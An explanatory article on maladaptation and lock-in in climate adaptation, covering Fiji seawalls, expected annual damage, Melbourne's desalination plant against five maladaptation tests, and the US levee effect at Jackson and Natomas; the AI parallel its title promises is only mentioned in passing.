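# Maladaptation and lock-in in climate defences, and parallel risks in defences against AI harms

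## How protection can raise risk: the basic ideas

Climate researchers use "maladaptation" for an action meant to reduce harm from climate change that ends up increasing it, either for the people it was meant to protect or for others. Lock-in often follows, as people, money and rules become tied to the defence until giving it up costs far more than it would have at the start. Both ideas come mainly from work on seawalls, river levees, irrigation and similar projects, but the same questions arise with other defences, including computer security software and tools that try to detect AI-written text.

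Two seawall projects on Vanua Levu, an island in Fiji, show how this can happen. In *Dam(n) seawalls*, Piggott-McKellar, Nunn and colleagues (2020) found that the walls had failed to protect the communities and were trapping water on the landward side, like a dam. The researchers blamed poor design and construction, and reported harm to the villagers' land and livelihoods. In *Climate adaptation projects sometimes exacerbate the problems they try to solve*, Chakraborty and Burgess (2023) report that a seawall on the island, funded by United States aid, held back debris as well as water.

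A seawall is a form of adaptation. The standard definitions come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The glossary of its 2022 assessment, *Annex II* (2022), defines adaptation as adjusting to the actual or expected climate and its effects, to moderate harm or take advantage of opportunities. It defines mitigation as cutting greenhouse gas emissions or enhancing the sinks that absorb them. Mitigation, such as replacing a coal plant with wind turbines, helps a little everywhere. Adaptation mostly works in one place, so it matters a great deal who gets it and who lives nearby.

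### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

A common shorthand treats risk as a product:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the harmful event, here a flood of a given size and likelihood. Exposure is the people and property in its way. Vulnerability is how badly the flood would harm them. For example, a house on stilts and a house with a basement may be equally exposed to a flood but sustain very different losses.

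If a wall makes floods five times rarer, but the property behind it then becomes five times as valuable, the risk is the same as before. If newcomers also build without raised floors because the ground now seems safe, the risk is higher than it was before the wall. Geographers call this the levee effect.

The IPCC describes "dynamic interactions" among the three factors instead of multiplying them. This is vaguer but closer to the truth, since a change in one factor can set off a change in another. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* for the same assessment describes a new part of the concept, which is the risk that human responses to climate change can introduce. Seawalls fit the usual scheme a bit awkwardly. In the IPCC's *Point of Departure and Key Concepts*, limiting greenhouse gases reduces hazards, while adaptation reduces exposure and vulnerability. A seawall is a form of adaptation,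 but it makes floods rarer on one stretch of ground, so it is simplest to think of it as lowering the local hazard.

### The 100-year flood and expected annual damage

Engineers usually design a flood defence to hold back floods up to a stated size, very often the 100-year flood. A flood of that size or larger has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year. A hundred years is only the average gap between such floods, so two can arrive in consecutive years.

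Over the life of a 30-year mortgage the chance is far from negligible. The probability of getting through one year without such a flood is 0.99, and the probability of getting through 30 in a row is 0.99^30, or about 0.74. So the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 0.26

or roughly 26%. Over a full century it is about 63%. The sum assumes that each year is independent of the last and that the 1% stays put, which is doubtful when the sea is rising. If the yearly chance doubled to 2%, the 30-year figure would be about 45%.

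To compare defences, planners need a single number that takes in floods of every size. Expected annual damage (EAD) is the average yearly loss, with the damage from each size of flood weighted by its yearly probability:

EAD = p₁D₁ + p₂D₂ + p₃D₃ + …

Here p is the probability that the worst flood of the year falls in a given size range, and D is the damage it would do. With a continuous range of floods, the sum becomes the area under a curve of damage against the probability of exceeding it. The table shows the calculation for an invented town whose levee stops every flood smaller than the 100-year flood and does nothing against larger ones. The last column assumes that the property at risk doubles in value after the levee is built.

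| Worst flood of the year | Yearly probability | Damage at the outset | Average yearly loss, no levee | With levee | With levee and twice the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year flood or larger, below 100-year | 9% | $1 million | $90,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 100-year flood or larger, below 500-year | 0.8% | $20 million | $160,000 | $160,000 | $320,000 |
| 500-year flood or larger | 0.2% | $100 million | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
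| Expected annual damage | | | $450,000 | $360,000 | $720,000 |

The levee in this example holds back every flood up to its design limit, including the ones residents remember, so they would have good reason to be pleased with it for most of their lives. The residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once a defence is in place, is $360,000 a year, and all of it comes from rare floods that few residents will ever have seen. Growth of 25% behind the levee is enough to cancel the saving. A real levee can also breach in a flood it should have held, which would add to the residual risk.

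Expected annual damage also has weaknesses. An average of $200,000 a year can make the risk look manageable, even when the town would lose nothing for generations and then $100 million in a week. Because the measure counts damage in money, a scheme that protects a few expensive houses can also score better than one that protects many cheap ones.

### What counts as maladaptation

The IPCC now defines maladaptation as "actions that may lead to increased risk of adverse climate-related outcomes". It lists higher greenhouse gas emissions, increased or shifted vulnerability, less equitable outcomes and lower welfare, "now or in the future", as ways this can happen. It adds that maladaptation is "most often" an unintended consequence. Because the definition says "may", a project can count as maladaptation before anything has gone wrong.

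The term "maladaptation" has been used in this sense for only about thirty years. Barnett and O'Neill (2010), in *Maladaptation*, trace it to a Canadian task force report that Smit edited in 1993 and to a 1997 article by Burton, which called policies and practices maladaptive if they increased vulnerability. Scheraga and Grambsch set a more demanding standard in 1998, describing adaptation whose ill effects are as serious as the climate impact it avoids. The IPCC's 2001 assessment defined maladaptation as "an adaptation that does not succeed in reducing vulnerability but increases it instead", but its next assessment, in 2007, gave no definition. Barnett and O'Neill emphasized harm to "other systems, sectors or social groups" and proposed five tests, which they applied to a desalination plant for Melbourne.

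The meaning of maladaptation has since broadened. In *How to avoid the risk of maladaptation?*, Higuera Roa, Walz and Nehren (2025) trace how it grew from vulnerability to include welfare, which the IPCC added in 2014, and then to Schipper's argument in 2020 that a measure can be maladaptive if it lowers climate risk at the expense of equity or poverty reduction. The reviewers found no universally accepted definition and considerable subjectivity in how people apply the existing ones. This is a problem because almost any large project leaves somebody worse off in some respect, so on the widest definition nearly everything is a little maladaptive. The IPCC more or less accepts this in one chapter of its 2022 assessment, which places each option on a continuum from successful adaptation to maladaptation according to its effects on people, ecosystems, equity and emissions, and whether it allows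 deeper change.

Even so, some things belong outside the category. One is plain failure. If a storm knocks down a new seawall in its first winter, the village has wasted its money, but its people may be about as safe as they were before. Barnett and O'Neill make this point: an unsuccessful adaptation may simply not have worked. The walls in Fiji did both. They failed to protect the villages from the sea, which is failure, and they held water on the land behind, which is maladaptation. (The line blurs if people took risks because they trusted the wall, or if the money was the only money they were going to get.)

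The other is a cost that people knowingly accept. A village might reasonably choose to lose its beach rather than its houses. The IPCC's glossary has a separate term, adverse side-effect, for the harm that a policy with one objective does to another objective. It matters who accepts the cost. In a case that Dickie and Jessop described when the 2022 assessment came out, a barrier was too short to shield a whole village. Tourists disliked the rock walls that replaced a resort's sandy beach, and some families faced bigger waves that the barrier diverted along the shore. A resort owner can weigh the loss of a beach against the protection of a building, but those families faced the waves whatever the owner decided.

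All of these judgments need a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, which people often leave out. In the invented town, expected annual damage rose 60%, from $450,000 to $720,000, after the levee and the growth. That suggests maladaptation if the levee caused the growth. But if the town would have doubled in value anyway, perhaps because of a new railway, its expected damage without a levee would have been $900,000, and the levee has cut it by a fifth. The town's present state can't settle which account is right, because that depends on how much of the growth the levee caused. One should also count the homes and jobs that came with the growth, and ask whether the same money could have paid for something better, such as raising the houses or building on higher ground.

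Barnett and O'Neill build this comparison into their tests with the phrase "relative to alternatives". For Higuera Roa and colleagues, whether an action is maladaptive also depends on the time horizon, the future climate the assessor uses as a baseline, and whose harms and benefits count. Getting the comparison wrong can itself cause harm. Barnett and O'Neill repeat a warning from Agrawal and Perrin about herders who move their animals during drought. Outsiders have frequently labelled this migration maladaptive, though detailed studies show it is a rational, long-standing way to maintain a livelihood.

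The published counts need the same caution. The IPCC's *Technical Summary* reports that about a third of the water-related adaptations it assessed had current or future maladaptive outcomes, while roughly a quarter had additional benefits. This shows that the problem is common, but not that a third of the projects were worse than doing nothing.

### Moral hazard and risk shifting

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss. A homeowner who expects the government to pay for repairs has less reason to raise the floor or to buy on higher ground. This may be a sensible and honest choice for the household, even though it raises the total loss. The term comes from insurance, but a public seawall can have the same effect if taxpayers elsewhere keep paying to maintain it.

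False security can also lead people to take less care, in this case because they misjudge the danger. A seawall can give false security because, as BloombergQuint's *Climate Responses That Backfire Are a Growing Problem, IPCC Says* explains, a wall that holds the water back now may not do so as the seas rise. The two problems need different remedies. Better flood maps may help someone who believes the risk has gone, but they will do little for someone who knows about the risk and expects a stranger to pay.

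Risk shifting is protection for one group or place that raises the risk to another. A flood wall diverts water, which can worsen flooding and erosion just past its end. Along rivers, the effect reaches further. In *Maladaptation* (Hood, 2022), a report for the news agency AFP, the climate scientist Friederike Otto gives the example of a dam that protects a small urban area for a limited time but makes matters worse along the rest of the river. Risk shifting differs from what the IPCC calls risk transfer, such as insurance, in which another party agrees to take on the financial loss in return for payment. Risk shifting moves the flood itself, often to people who have not agreed to it.

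Harm can also follow when a defence works very well. Hood reports on a fishing village near the mouth of the Volta River in Ghana, where sea barriers stopped the erosion. An engineer measuring waves and erosion would have recorded a success. But the land became attractive, and a large property developer, working closely with the local government, took it over for luxury beachfront chalets. The villagers had to leave. Kwame Owusu-Daaku, who studied the case, calls it "maladaptation opportunism".

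### Lock-in

The IPCC uses "lock-in" to describe a situation in which past developments determine or constrain a system's future development. In defences, lock-in has four main sources.

- Sunk capital. The money already in a wall is gone whatever happens next, and in strict logic it should not count. But the wall itself is still there, and adding half a metre to it usually costs less this year than starting on something else. A long run of such years can add up to a very expensive wall. Officials who approved the first stage may also be reluctant to call it a mistake.
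- People who now depend on the defence. Families and firms move in behind it, take out loans against their buildings and vote. By then, removing the wall would do a kind of harm that never building it would not have done.
- Rules written around it. Planning permission, building codes and insurance prices may all take the defence for granted, so a change of course means rewriting each of them, often through different offices.
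- Skills and alternatives that have lapsed. People who no longer expect floods stop raising their floors and keeping boats. The land they might have moved to fills up with other things. The herders' migration is an example of a practice that could disappear this way if officials spent a generation discouraging it.

Lock-in alone is not evidence of a bad decision. Sewers lock cities in too, and few people regret them. Lock-in becomes a problem when the hazard keeps growing and the defence can't be expanded to match it at an affordable cost.

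The IPCC gave essentially this warning in 2022, with high confidence. It said seawalls "effectively reduce impacts to people and assets in the short-term", but can also create lock-ins and increase exposure in the long term unless they form part of a long-term adaptive plan. The word "effectively" was missing from a near-final draft by the scientists, which Climate Home News saw and Progressive Charlestown's *Green buffers are generally better for protecting coastal communities than concrete defenses* (2022) quotes. Press coverage, by contrast, tended to make the warning sound stronger. Hood's article reports the IPCC as saying that sea walls, dykes and flood-control gates "create long-term lock-in". In the Technical Summary, the subject of that phrase is "inappropriate responses to climate change", a broader category that doesn't imply that every dike creates lock-in.

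The IPCC gives hard coastal defences a high ratio of benefits to costs during this century where a lot of property stands close together. But it expects them to reach their limits by the end of the century or sooner, depending on the place and the rate of sea level rise, and it holds that only avoidance and relocation eliminate coastal risk in the long run. Marjolijn Haasnoot, a Dutch water researcher, made the same point in Water News Europe's *IPCC*, saying that hard defences "are not wrong, but you cannot keep investing in them forever".

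Relocation is cheapest before a town has grown up behind its wall, but it is likely to look extravagant then because the wall is working. The IPCC expects that relocation may later be the only feasible option left, and by then there will be more people to move.

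## Melbourne's desalination plant: five tests for maladaptation

In June 2007 the Premier of Victoria, the Australian state whose capital is Melbourne, declared a water crisis and announced two projects. One was a desalination plant near the town of Wonthaggi that could produce 150 gigalitres of drinking water a year from seawater. (A gigalitre is a billion litres, about 400 Olympic swimming pools.) The other was the Sugarloaf Pipeline, which was to carry another 75 gigalitres a year to the city from an irrigation scheme in the north of the state. Melbourne's rainfall had been below its long-term average every year since late 1996, and from March 2008 the city's reservoirs were on average less than 30% full.

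Barnett and O'Neill used the two projects to demonstrate their five tests for maladaptation. They wrote *Maladaptation* in 2009, near the end of the drought and before the plant had produced any water, and concluded that the projects failed every test. The plant now has more than a decade of history against which to check their conclusion.

### The five tests

On Barnett and O'Neill's list, an action is maladaptive if, relative to the alternatives, it

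- increases greenhouse gas emissions
- puts a disproportionate burden on the most vulnerable
- has high opportunity costs, meaning that the same money could have bought something better
- reduces people's incentive to adapt
- sets a path that limits the choices of future generations.

Desalination takes a lot of electricity. Barnett and O'Neill cite an official inquiry's estimate that running the plant would produce over 900,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year. If that assumes full output, it comes to about 6 kilograms for every thousand litres. Supporters replied that the plant would be carbon neutral because new renewable power would match its demand. Barnett and O'Neill argued that this new capacity, equal to 70–90% of the renewable capacity then in place, could have cut existing emissions if the city had found its water elsewhere. That is true if somebody would have built it without the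 plant, which they don't show.

They had two complaints about the burden on the vulnerable. The projects would cost at least AU$4.25 billion, which the water utility planned to recover by raising water prices by about 11% a year from 2009 to 2013. Four such rises would increase prices by about 52% in total. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income on water, and wealthier households have more ways to reduce their use, partly because they are more likely to own their homes. The plant would also stand on thirteen sites significant to the Bunurong Aboriginal community, who vehemently opposed it.

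For opportunity costs, the main alternative was to clean wastewater to the highest standard and pump it into the reservoirs. Barnett and O'Neill reported that this would supply 42% more water than the plant and pipeline together, at 60% of the cost. On those figures, each litre would cost well under half as much (0.60 ÷ 1.42 ≈ 0.42). If right, this would be their most damaging finding, but the wastewater estimate comes from a 2003 government paper, four years before the Premier announced the projects, and early estimates for public works are often too low. They also favoured rainwater tanks, which a study for three environmental groups had found cheaper than the planned projects for houses with large roofs, but tanks fill least in a drought. Barnett and O'Neill also objected that the pipeline would reduce flows in the already stressed Murray River and that the plant would harm nearby seabed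 life.

The incentive test concerned households' water-saving habits. During the drought, rebates and public education had led many households, at low cost, to install tanks, reuse grey water, take shorter showers and replace thirsty plants with native ones. Barnett and O'Neill predicted that the two projects would undo these changes by moving responsibility from households to the government, but they gave no data from cities that had already built such plants.

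Finally, large works commit money and institutions to a course that is hard to change. Barnett and O'Neill's example was a US$34 million desalination plant that Santa Barbara, California, built in 1990. They wrote in 2009 that the city had never used it, because plenty of rain had fallen since. Santa Barbara called the plant an "insurance policy", but they thought it more likely that the city kept it because it had already spent the money. But insurance can be worth buying even if it is never used. Whether Santa Barbara wasted its money depends on how likely a bad drought was and what other water would have cost, and *Maladaptation* gives neither figure.

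None of the five tests measures the benefit of the water, so a project that saved a city from running dry could fail all of them. Barnett and O'Neill could fairly reply that their alternatives would have supplied the water too, which is why the phrase "relative to alternatives" matters so much. Their verdict that the plant was maladaptive is strong if recycling on that scale was practicable in 2007, but otherwise much of it just lists the drawbacks of securing enough water.

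### From mothballs to a record order

For several years the plant seemed to repeat Santa Barbara's experience. Building started in 2009, when the huge Thomson reservoir had fallen to 16.5% of its capacity, according to Stock & Land's *floods mean the costly desal plant is not needed*. By the time the plant was finished, the city's reservoirs were at 81%, and it was mothballed immediately. The Victorian Government records 23.9 gigalitres of water from commissioning in 2012, then none until the 2016–17 financial year.

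Dry weather eventually returned, and the reservoirs were down to 49.6% in May 2019. SBS's *Desal tops up Melbourne water storages* reports that an order for 125 gigalitres, the largest up to then, began to flow with the level at 49.8%. Several wet years followed. With the reservoirs above 90%, the government halted the 2022–23 order when the plant had delivered 3.4 of the 15 gigalitres, as the Premier of Victoria's *Managing Victoria's Water Supply* announced, and ordered nothing for 2023–24. In defence of the plant, the Premier of Victoria's *Melbourne Water Supply In Healthy Position* credited it with supplying around 25% of "storage capacity" since 2016. That figure compares several years of deliveries, about 450 gigalitres, with the 1,812 gigalitres the reservoirs can hold at one time, and the plant supplied less than a quarter of what the city drank over those years.

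Another dry spell soon followed. Between October 2024 and September 2025 the reservoirs fell from 90% to 73% full, the biggest annual fall since the Millennium Drought of 1997–2009, according to Melbourne Water's *2026/27 Desalinated Water Order Advice* (2026). The government ordered 50 gigalitres for 2025–26. According to Melbourne Water's *Desalinated water to continue to boost storages* (2026), it ordered the full 150 gigalitres for 2026–27, a record, after the reservoirs fell to 67.1% at the end of March. Deliveries began a month early, on 1 June. By 1 September the reservoirs had recovered to 69.3%, and Eco News' *Melbourne's Annual Water Outlook* (2026) reports that desalinated water made up more than a third of the winter's rise. Water restrictions were still possible for the summer.

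The plant delivered 505 gigalitres between 2016–17 and the record order, about a third of what it could have produced. Its customers sometimes make deliveries sound steadier than they were. Barwon Water, which serves the nearby city of Geelong, counts "large-scale deliveries in 8 of the past 10 years" in its *Victorian Desalination Plant order* (2026). That seems to include 2022–23, when the plant delivered only 3.4 gigalitres.

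### Does the record overturn the verdict?

The plant's record shows that it was not a white elephant. Melbourne Water estimates that the city uses 50–70 gigalitres a year more than flows into its reservoirs, and the plant has supplied an average of about 50 gigalitres a year since 2016–17. But Barnett and O'Neill mainly argued that the plant was worse than the alternatives. Later use can't refute that, because a city that owns a desalination plant will run it in a dry spell whether or not it should have built one.

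Melbourne Water's modelling illustrates the difference. Its analysts took 112 years of river flow data and adjusted the older years to match the drier climate since 1997. They then simulated reservoir levels over the next three and a half years for each of the seven orders the contract allows, using 112 different sequences of flows. The table shows how often the level fell below 75%, the point at which the water companies start acting against a possible drought.

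| Order for 2026–27 | Below 75% in November 2026 | Below 75% in November 2027 | Below 75% in November 2028 | Average production cost over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 64% | 47% | $181 million |
| 50 gigalitres | 46% | 58% | 43% | $190 million |
| 100 gigalitres | 43% | 46% | 37% | $210 million |
| 150 gigalitres | 43% | 27% | 25% | $239 million |

For an extra $58 million, the full order cuts the chance of a low level in November 2027 from 64% to 27%. But if the weather turns wet, full reservoirs may spill water that the city could have had cheaply. In a tenth of the sequences, the full order led to the loss of 62 gigalitres or more in the first year. Even so, the order looks like reasonable value. The costs work out at roughly 70 cents per thousand litres, so they evidently leave out the cost of building the plant. That is the correct way to choose an order in 2026,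 because the construction money is spent whatever the government decides, but in 2007 it had not yet been spent. Spreading the $3.5 billion that Stock & Land gives for the plant over the 505 gigalitres delivered so far adds up to nearly $7 per thousand litres, before interest, though this figure will keep falling as the plant delivers more.

The simulations don't show what Melbourne would have faced without the plant, either, because in every one the city can order more desalinated water in the second and third years. The plant's 505 gigalitres equal 28% of the reservoirs' capacity, so as a rough estimate, storage without them would have been about 39% in March 2026. That is below the 45% at which the most severe restrictions become available. But this estimate exaggerates the plant's contribution, because the reservoirs were close to their maximum operating level at the start of 2024, and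 emptier ones would have caught more of the rain in the wet years before that. Restrictions would also have reduced demand as storage fell. Counting only the 50 gigalitres delivered since the start of 2024 gives a low estimate of 2.7 percentage points. So the plant added somewhere between 3 and 28 points. This range still leaves out the comparison Barnett and O'Neill wanted, with a city that had recycled its wastewater instead.

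Their emissions finding is easier to check. If emissions rise and fall with output, the plant has been responsible for about 300,000 tonnes a year on average, a third of the figure they used, before counting any renewable power bought to offset it. The average is low because the plant sat idle for years, which also made its water expensive.

The prediction about household habits looks weak. Daily use per person rose from 160 litres in 2014–15 to 169 litres in 2024–25, according to Melbourne Water, and then fell to about 159 litres in the year to September 2026. That is above the official target of 150 litres but close to the 2014–15 level. The plant may still have affected habits, since nobody knows how much water people would have used without it. Total demand on the system grew by 17% over those eleven years, which Melbourne Water attributes to population growth and the needs of regional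 towns.

The warning about path dependency has held up better. The contract allows annual orders to vary from zero to 150 gigalitres, but more people have come to rely on the plant. An upgrade finished in 2025 allows up to 22 gigalitres a year to flow from Melbourne to Geelong, and in February 2026 the pipeline was meeting about half of the Geelong region's demand. Melbourne Water now says that without regular desalination the reservoirs would tend to decline, and that the region will probably need another new source of water within about ten years. The options include expanded desalination and recycled water. Relying on a plant that works is a milder problem than relying on a wall that may fail, but Melbourne could not now give up the plant without replacing it.

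The 2010 verdict was too confident. The argument about cost has not been refuted, but it remains unproven because it rests on one old estimate for a scheme that Melbourne did not build.

### Other ways to classify the plant

Researchers have proposed several other schemes since 2010, and the plant comes out differently depending on the scheme.

Juhola and colleagues (2016) sorted maladaptation into three types by where the harm falls. *The politics of defining maladaptation* (Boutroue, Bourblanc and colleagues, 2022) summarizes them as rebounding vulnerability, which affects the people the project was meant to help; shifting vulnerability, which affects others; and eroding sustainable development. If Melbourne's households stopped saving water and then faced a drought too severe for the plant to cover, that would be rebounding vulnerability. Damage to the Bunurong sites is shifting vulnerability,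 and the emissions erode sustainable development. The scheme is useful because assessors must name who is harmed. But it counts only unintended results. Taken strictly, that excludes any harm planners foresaw and accepted, such as the price rises the utility published in advance, which seems too lenient when the harm falls on other people.

Magnan and colleagues, also in 2016, argued that maladaptation is a process rather than an end state, and that many causes keep changing it over different periods and distances. On this view it makes little sense to give the plant one final grade, because it could have been a burden in 2012, a great help in 2019 and a burden again in 2022. The important question is whether the city is becoming more or less able to cope with drought. This view probably describes Melbourne's experience most accurately, but it is less helpful to a Premier who has to decide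 whether to sign the contract.

*Navigating the continuum between adaptation and maladaptation* (Reckien, Magnan and colleagues, 2023) scored 24 kinds of adaptation from 1 to 4 on six criteria: ecosystems, emissions, the potential for deeper social change, and the effects on low-income people, on women and girls, and on marginalized ethnic groups. A score of 2 is the turning point between harm and benefit. The average was 2.3. Options for water security averaged 2.1, just on the beneficial side, and hard coastal defences had the lowest score, 1.0.

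Desalination was not one of the 24 options, but on Barnett and O'Neill's evidence the Wonthaggi plant would score low on most of the six criteria. It uses a lot of energy, harms the seabed, raises poor households' bills, disturbs Aboriginal sites and lets the city carry on much as before. Their strongest argument is about cost, which is not among the criteria, so a recycling scheme at 60% of the price would score no better for being cheaper. The average also leaves out the number of people an option could help, which is used only as a separate filter. Reckien and colleagues acknowledge that averaging across case studies hides the local circumstances that decide whether a project succeeds, so a score for a whole class of projects can't settle an argument about one plant.

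The EPA Interest Group Climate Change Adaptation, a group of European environment agencies, proposes general assessment criteria in *Supporting successful adaptation and limiting maladaptation to climate change* (2025). It also draws lessons and recommendations from case studies on particular themes.

Higuera Roa and colleagues tried in 2025 to merge the earlier schemes. They describe four forms of maladaptation. A project can reinforce risk for the people it targets, transfer risk to others, propagate it to both groups, or induce a new kind of risk. The harm may come through greater exposure or sensitivity, a reduced ability to adapt, a worse hazard, or some other risk entering the system. For a desalination plant, an obvious induced risk is that the water supply comes to depend on the price of electricity.

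Their definition compares conditions after a decision with conditions before it. The plant does well on water by that standard, since Melbourne in 2007 had emptying reservoirs and no supply independent of rain. But they add a rule, taken from earlier work by Jones and colleagues, that a decision is not maladaptive if it was the least harmful course reasonably available at the time. This brings back the comparison with alternatives, including the dispute about recycled wastewater. The assessor must also consider what Victoria's government could have built in 2007 with the money, knowledge and institutions it had. Barnett and O'Neill's phrase doesn't specify whether an alternative has to be practicable or only cheaper on paper. The rule seems fair, because nobody can choose an option that doesn't exist, but it also gives governments a reason to describe every rejected option as impossible.

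Higuera Roa and colleagues also count inaction as a decision that can be maladaptive. None of Barnett and O'Neill's tests covers the risk of a government waiting too long, which was what worried the Premier in 2007.

It may be better not to classify the plant as either a success or a maladaptation. Tubi and Williams, in *Beyond binary outcomes in climate adaptation*, use desalination as their example of an adaptation that falls in the large space between success and harm. Their list of possible harms includes the exposure of coastal plants to rising seas, which Barnett and O'Neill left out.

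### Who decides what is maladaptive

A more basic objection is that the label is partly political. The herders whose drought migration outsiders wrongly called maladaptive are one example.

Boutroue and colleagues make the general case from three water projects, using interviews, press coverage and official documents. In each, people disagreed about what the alternatives were, whose area counted and how far ahead to look. They also argue that better data will not end such disputes. If it could, they reason, controversy should fade as a project moves from plan to operation, yet they found it as intense in an advanced project as in one that had not started. This evidence is suggestive, but comparing three different projects in three countries is a weak substitute for following one project from beginning to end.

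The French project, Aqua Domitia, pipes water from the Rhône across the Languedoc, at a cost of about €346 million. Supporters say it will relieve overused groundwater and protect vineyards in a drier climate. Critics say that BRL, the company behind it, already had more water than it could sell and needed new customers. A scientific council for the river basin called BRL's demand forecasts "optimistic" and insufficiently justified. Opponents added that towns in the region were losing up to 40–45% of their water through leaks, and that nobody had compared the project's cost with that of cheaper options such as fixing the leaks. Barnett and O'Neill's opportunity cost test applies here too, and the main difficulty was that the forecasts came from BRL, which had an interest in the result.

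In Andalusia, in southern Spain, officials and farmers disagreed about the time scale of adapting to drought. The regional government subsidized more efficient irrigation for groups of farmers who promised to use at least 5% less water, but it planned to check the savings for only five years. Officials feared that farmers would then use the saved water to irrigate more land, as had happened under an earlier programme, so they proposed permanently reducing the farmers' water rights by the amount saved. Farmers thought this unfair and said they needed the saved water as a reserve for dry years. The government dropped the idea in 2018. Both sides could claim to be adapting to drought, because the officials wanted to protect the river basin over decades and the farmers wanted to protect their farms in the next bad year. They could not have settled which goal should come first by measuring the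 flow more accurately.

Boutroue and colleagues accept that maladaptation has a physical side as well as a political one. In Melbourne, the emissions, the water delivered and the bills can all be measured. The political questions are how much the Bunurong sites should weigh against the water supply of five million people, and who gets to decide. A list of criteria can at least stop a government from leaving the sites out, but it can't determine how much weight they should get.

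Their South African case is the most relevant to Melbourne. Cape Town nearly ran out of water in 2018, after three years of drought, and a marine salvage expert proposed towing icebergs from Antarctica to supply it. National water agencies were interested, but the city was not, saying the water would probably cost five times as much as other sources. The city's earlier choices are more instructive than the iceberg proposal, which would seem an easy case for Barnett and O'Neill's tests given the fuel needed for towing. A 2007 planning study had supported desalination, among other options. National and local government could not agree on who should pay, and the city concentrated on reducing demand, which is close to what Barnett and O'Neill were recommending for Melbourne at about the same time.

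The policy worked well by South African standards until the drought came. Then Cape Town had to impose drastic restrictions, raise water prices steeply and install three temporary desalination plants at great expense. Poorer families suffered most, since they could not afford bottled water. Some water experts called the decision to rely on saving water a "fatal mistake", and by 2021 the city was planning a permanent desalination plant. The comparison with Melbourne is slightly unfair to Barnett and O'Neill, because their largest alternative, recycled wastewater, would have added to the supply as well as reducing waste. But the test about burdens on the vulnerable, which counted against Melbourne's plant, would have supported building one in Cape Town.

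## River levees in the United States and the building behind them

A levee is a raised bank or wall that keeps river or sea water off land. It can fail overnight, whereas Melbourne has months of warning when its reservoirs run low. When a levee fails, the people behind it may face a worse flood than any their town had before. The flood can be worse largely because of the levee effect, an idea researchers usually trace to Gilbert White's *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), a doctoral dissertation in geography.

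White wrote that "floods are 'acts of God,' but flood losses are largely acts of man". Floods do little damage where people have put nothing in their way. He complained that the prevailing view of floods neglected other ways of adjusting to them, and he compared levees and dams with raising the land, altering buildings, changing crops, zoning, relocation and insurance. He wanted people to continue using the floodplains, and to use their resources "most effectively" while limiting the harm, which in some places would mean building a levee.

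To control floods, the federal government mostly built levees and dams. It spent $4 billion on flood control between 1936 and the late 1950s, but a team that White led in Chicago found that people were still building on floodplains, as Resources' *The rush to build below the flood marks* reported. White's 1966 task force report, quoted in the National Academies' *Flood Risk Management Behind Levees*, gave three reasons for this. Some people did not know about the hazard, some expected more federal protection, and some made a profit while society bore the cost.

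The levee effect works roughly like this:

1. The levee stops the small, frequent floods.
2. Memories of flooding fade, and newcomers have none.
3. People build on land that now seems safe, and take fewer precautions.
4. A flood eventually overtops or breaches the levee, and there is much more for it to destroy.
5. The survivors ask for a higher levee, and the sequence starts again.

At the 1964 groundbreaking for a levee in Jackson, Mississippi, local officials promised an end to the city's devastating floods. Construction finished in 1968, and tens of millions of dollars' worth of development followed. In April 1979 the Pearl River spilled over and through the levee and flooded the area up to 14 feet deep, although the flow was below the levee's design capacity. The National Academies report that the damage cost far more than it would have if nobody had built the levee and the floodplain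 had stayed empty. That comparison somewhat overstates the levee's contribution to the damage, because some building would probably have gone ahead without it.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 homes stand on land that floods once in ten years on average, and each flood costs $50,000 a home. Expected annual damage is

0.1 × 100 × $50,000 = $500,000

A levee then cuts the floods to one in 100 years, but each one costs $200,000 a home. The damage per home rises because only a large flood gets past the levee, water from a breach arrives fast, and the rest of the levee can hold it in afterwards. Newer houses may also have lower floors. With N homes, expected annual damage is now

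0.01 × N × $200,000 = $2,000 × N

| | Homes | Expected annual damage | Cost of one flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 100 | $500,000 | $5 million |
| Levee | 100 | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Levee | 250 | $500,000 | $50 million |
| Levee | 400 | $800,000 | $80 million |
| No levee | 250 | $1,250,000 | $12.5 million |

The levee at first reduces expected damage by $300,000 a year. That saving disappears once there are 250 homes, and with more homes than that, expected damage is higher than it was originally. A single flood then costs at least $50 million, up from $5 million. But if the extra 150 homes would have been built without the levee, as in the bottom row, the levee saves $750,000 a year.

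The example also assumes that the levee doesn't change the height of the river. A levee stops the river from spreading over its floodplain, so the same flow passes through a narrower space and rises higher. In 2012, Heine and Pinter examined records from 203 river gauges in Illinois and Iowa and found that levees caused increases in high water levels that were "abrupt, statistically significant, and generally large in magnitude". The higher water threatens people outside the levee and also the levee itself. If it turned the 100-year flood in the example into an 80-year flood, the saving would disappear at 200 homes instead of 250.

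### Natomas

The Natomas Basin is about 55,000 acres of low, flat land beside Sacramento, the capital of California, where the American and Sacramento rivers meet. Landowners began draining it for farming in the late nineteenth century, and a ring of levees about 42 miles long now surrounds it. Much of the ground lies below the rivers' flood level, so a levee breach could fill the basin. A 1993 estimate put 59% of it under more than 13 feet of water in such a flood. The depth would hardly depend on the size of the flood, because even a modest one could fill the basin through a weak spot in the levees.

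In February 1986 the rivers nearly flooded Sacramento. The flow from Folsom Dam, upstream on the American River, peaked at 132,000 cubic feet per second, above the 115,000 engineers had planned for. According to the National Academies, a few more hours of rain would have caused a major disaster. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, the federal agency that builds and inspects many American levees, then estimated that the Sacramento River levees would hold back only a 40-year flood.

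That rating should have brought in federal rules requiring raised floors in new houses. Congress instead exempted Natomas and some neighbouring areas for four years from 1988, the first such exemption in the national flood insurance programme. The programme's head objected that policyholders and taxpayers elsewhere would pay for losses to the new houses. Even so, from 1990 the city held back most new housing in the basin until the levees improved.

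The Corps' certification that the area could withstand a 100-year flood led to "skyrocketing development", according to Insurance Journal (2006). Insurance Journal (2008) reported in January that a new Corps review had found that some levee sections were too low and that water was seeping under and through others. The Corps and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) said that builders would have to put any new construction 20 feet above the ground. New flood maps in December effectively stopped housebuilding in what had been one of the city's fastest-growing areas, according to Insurance Journal (2008).

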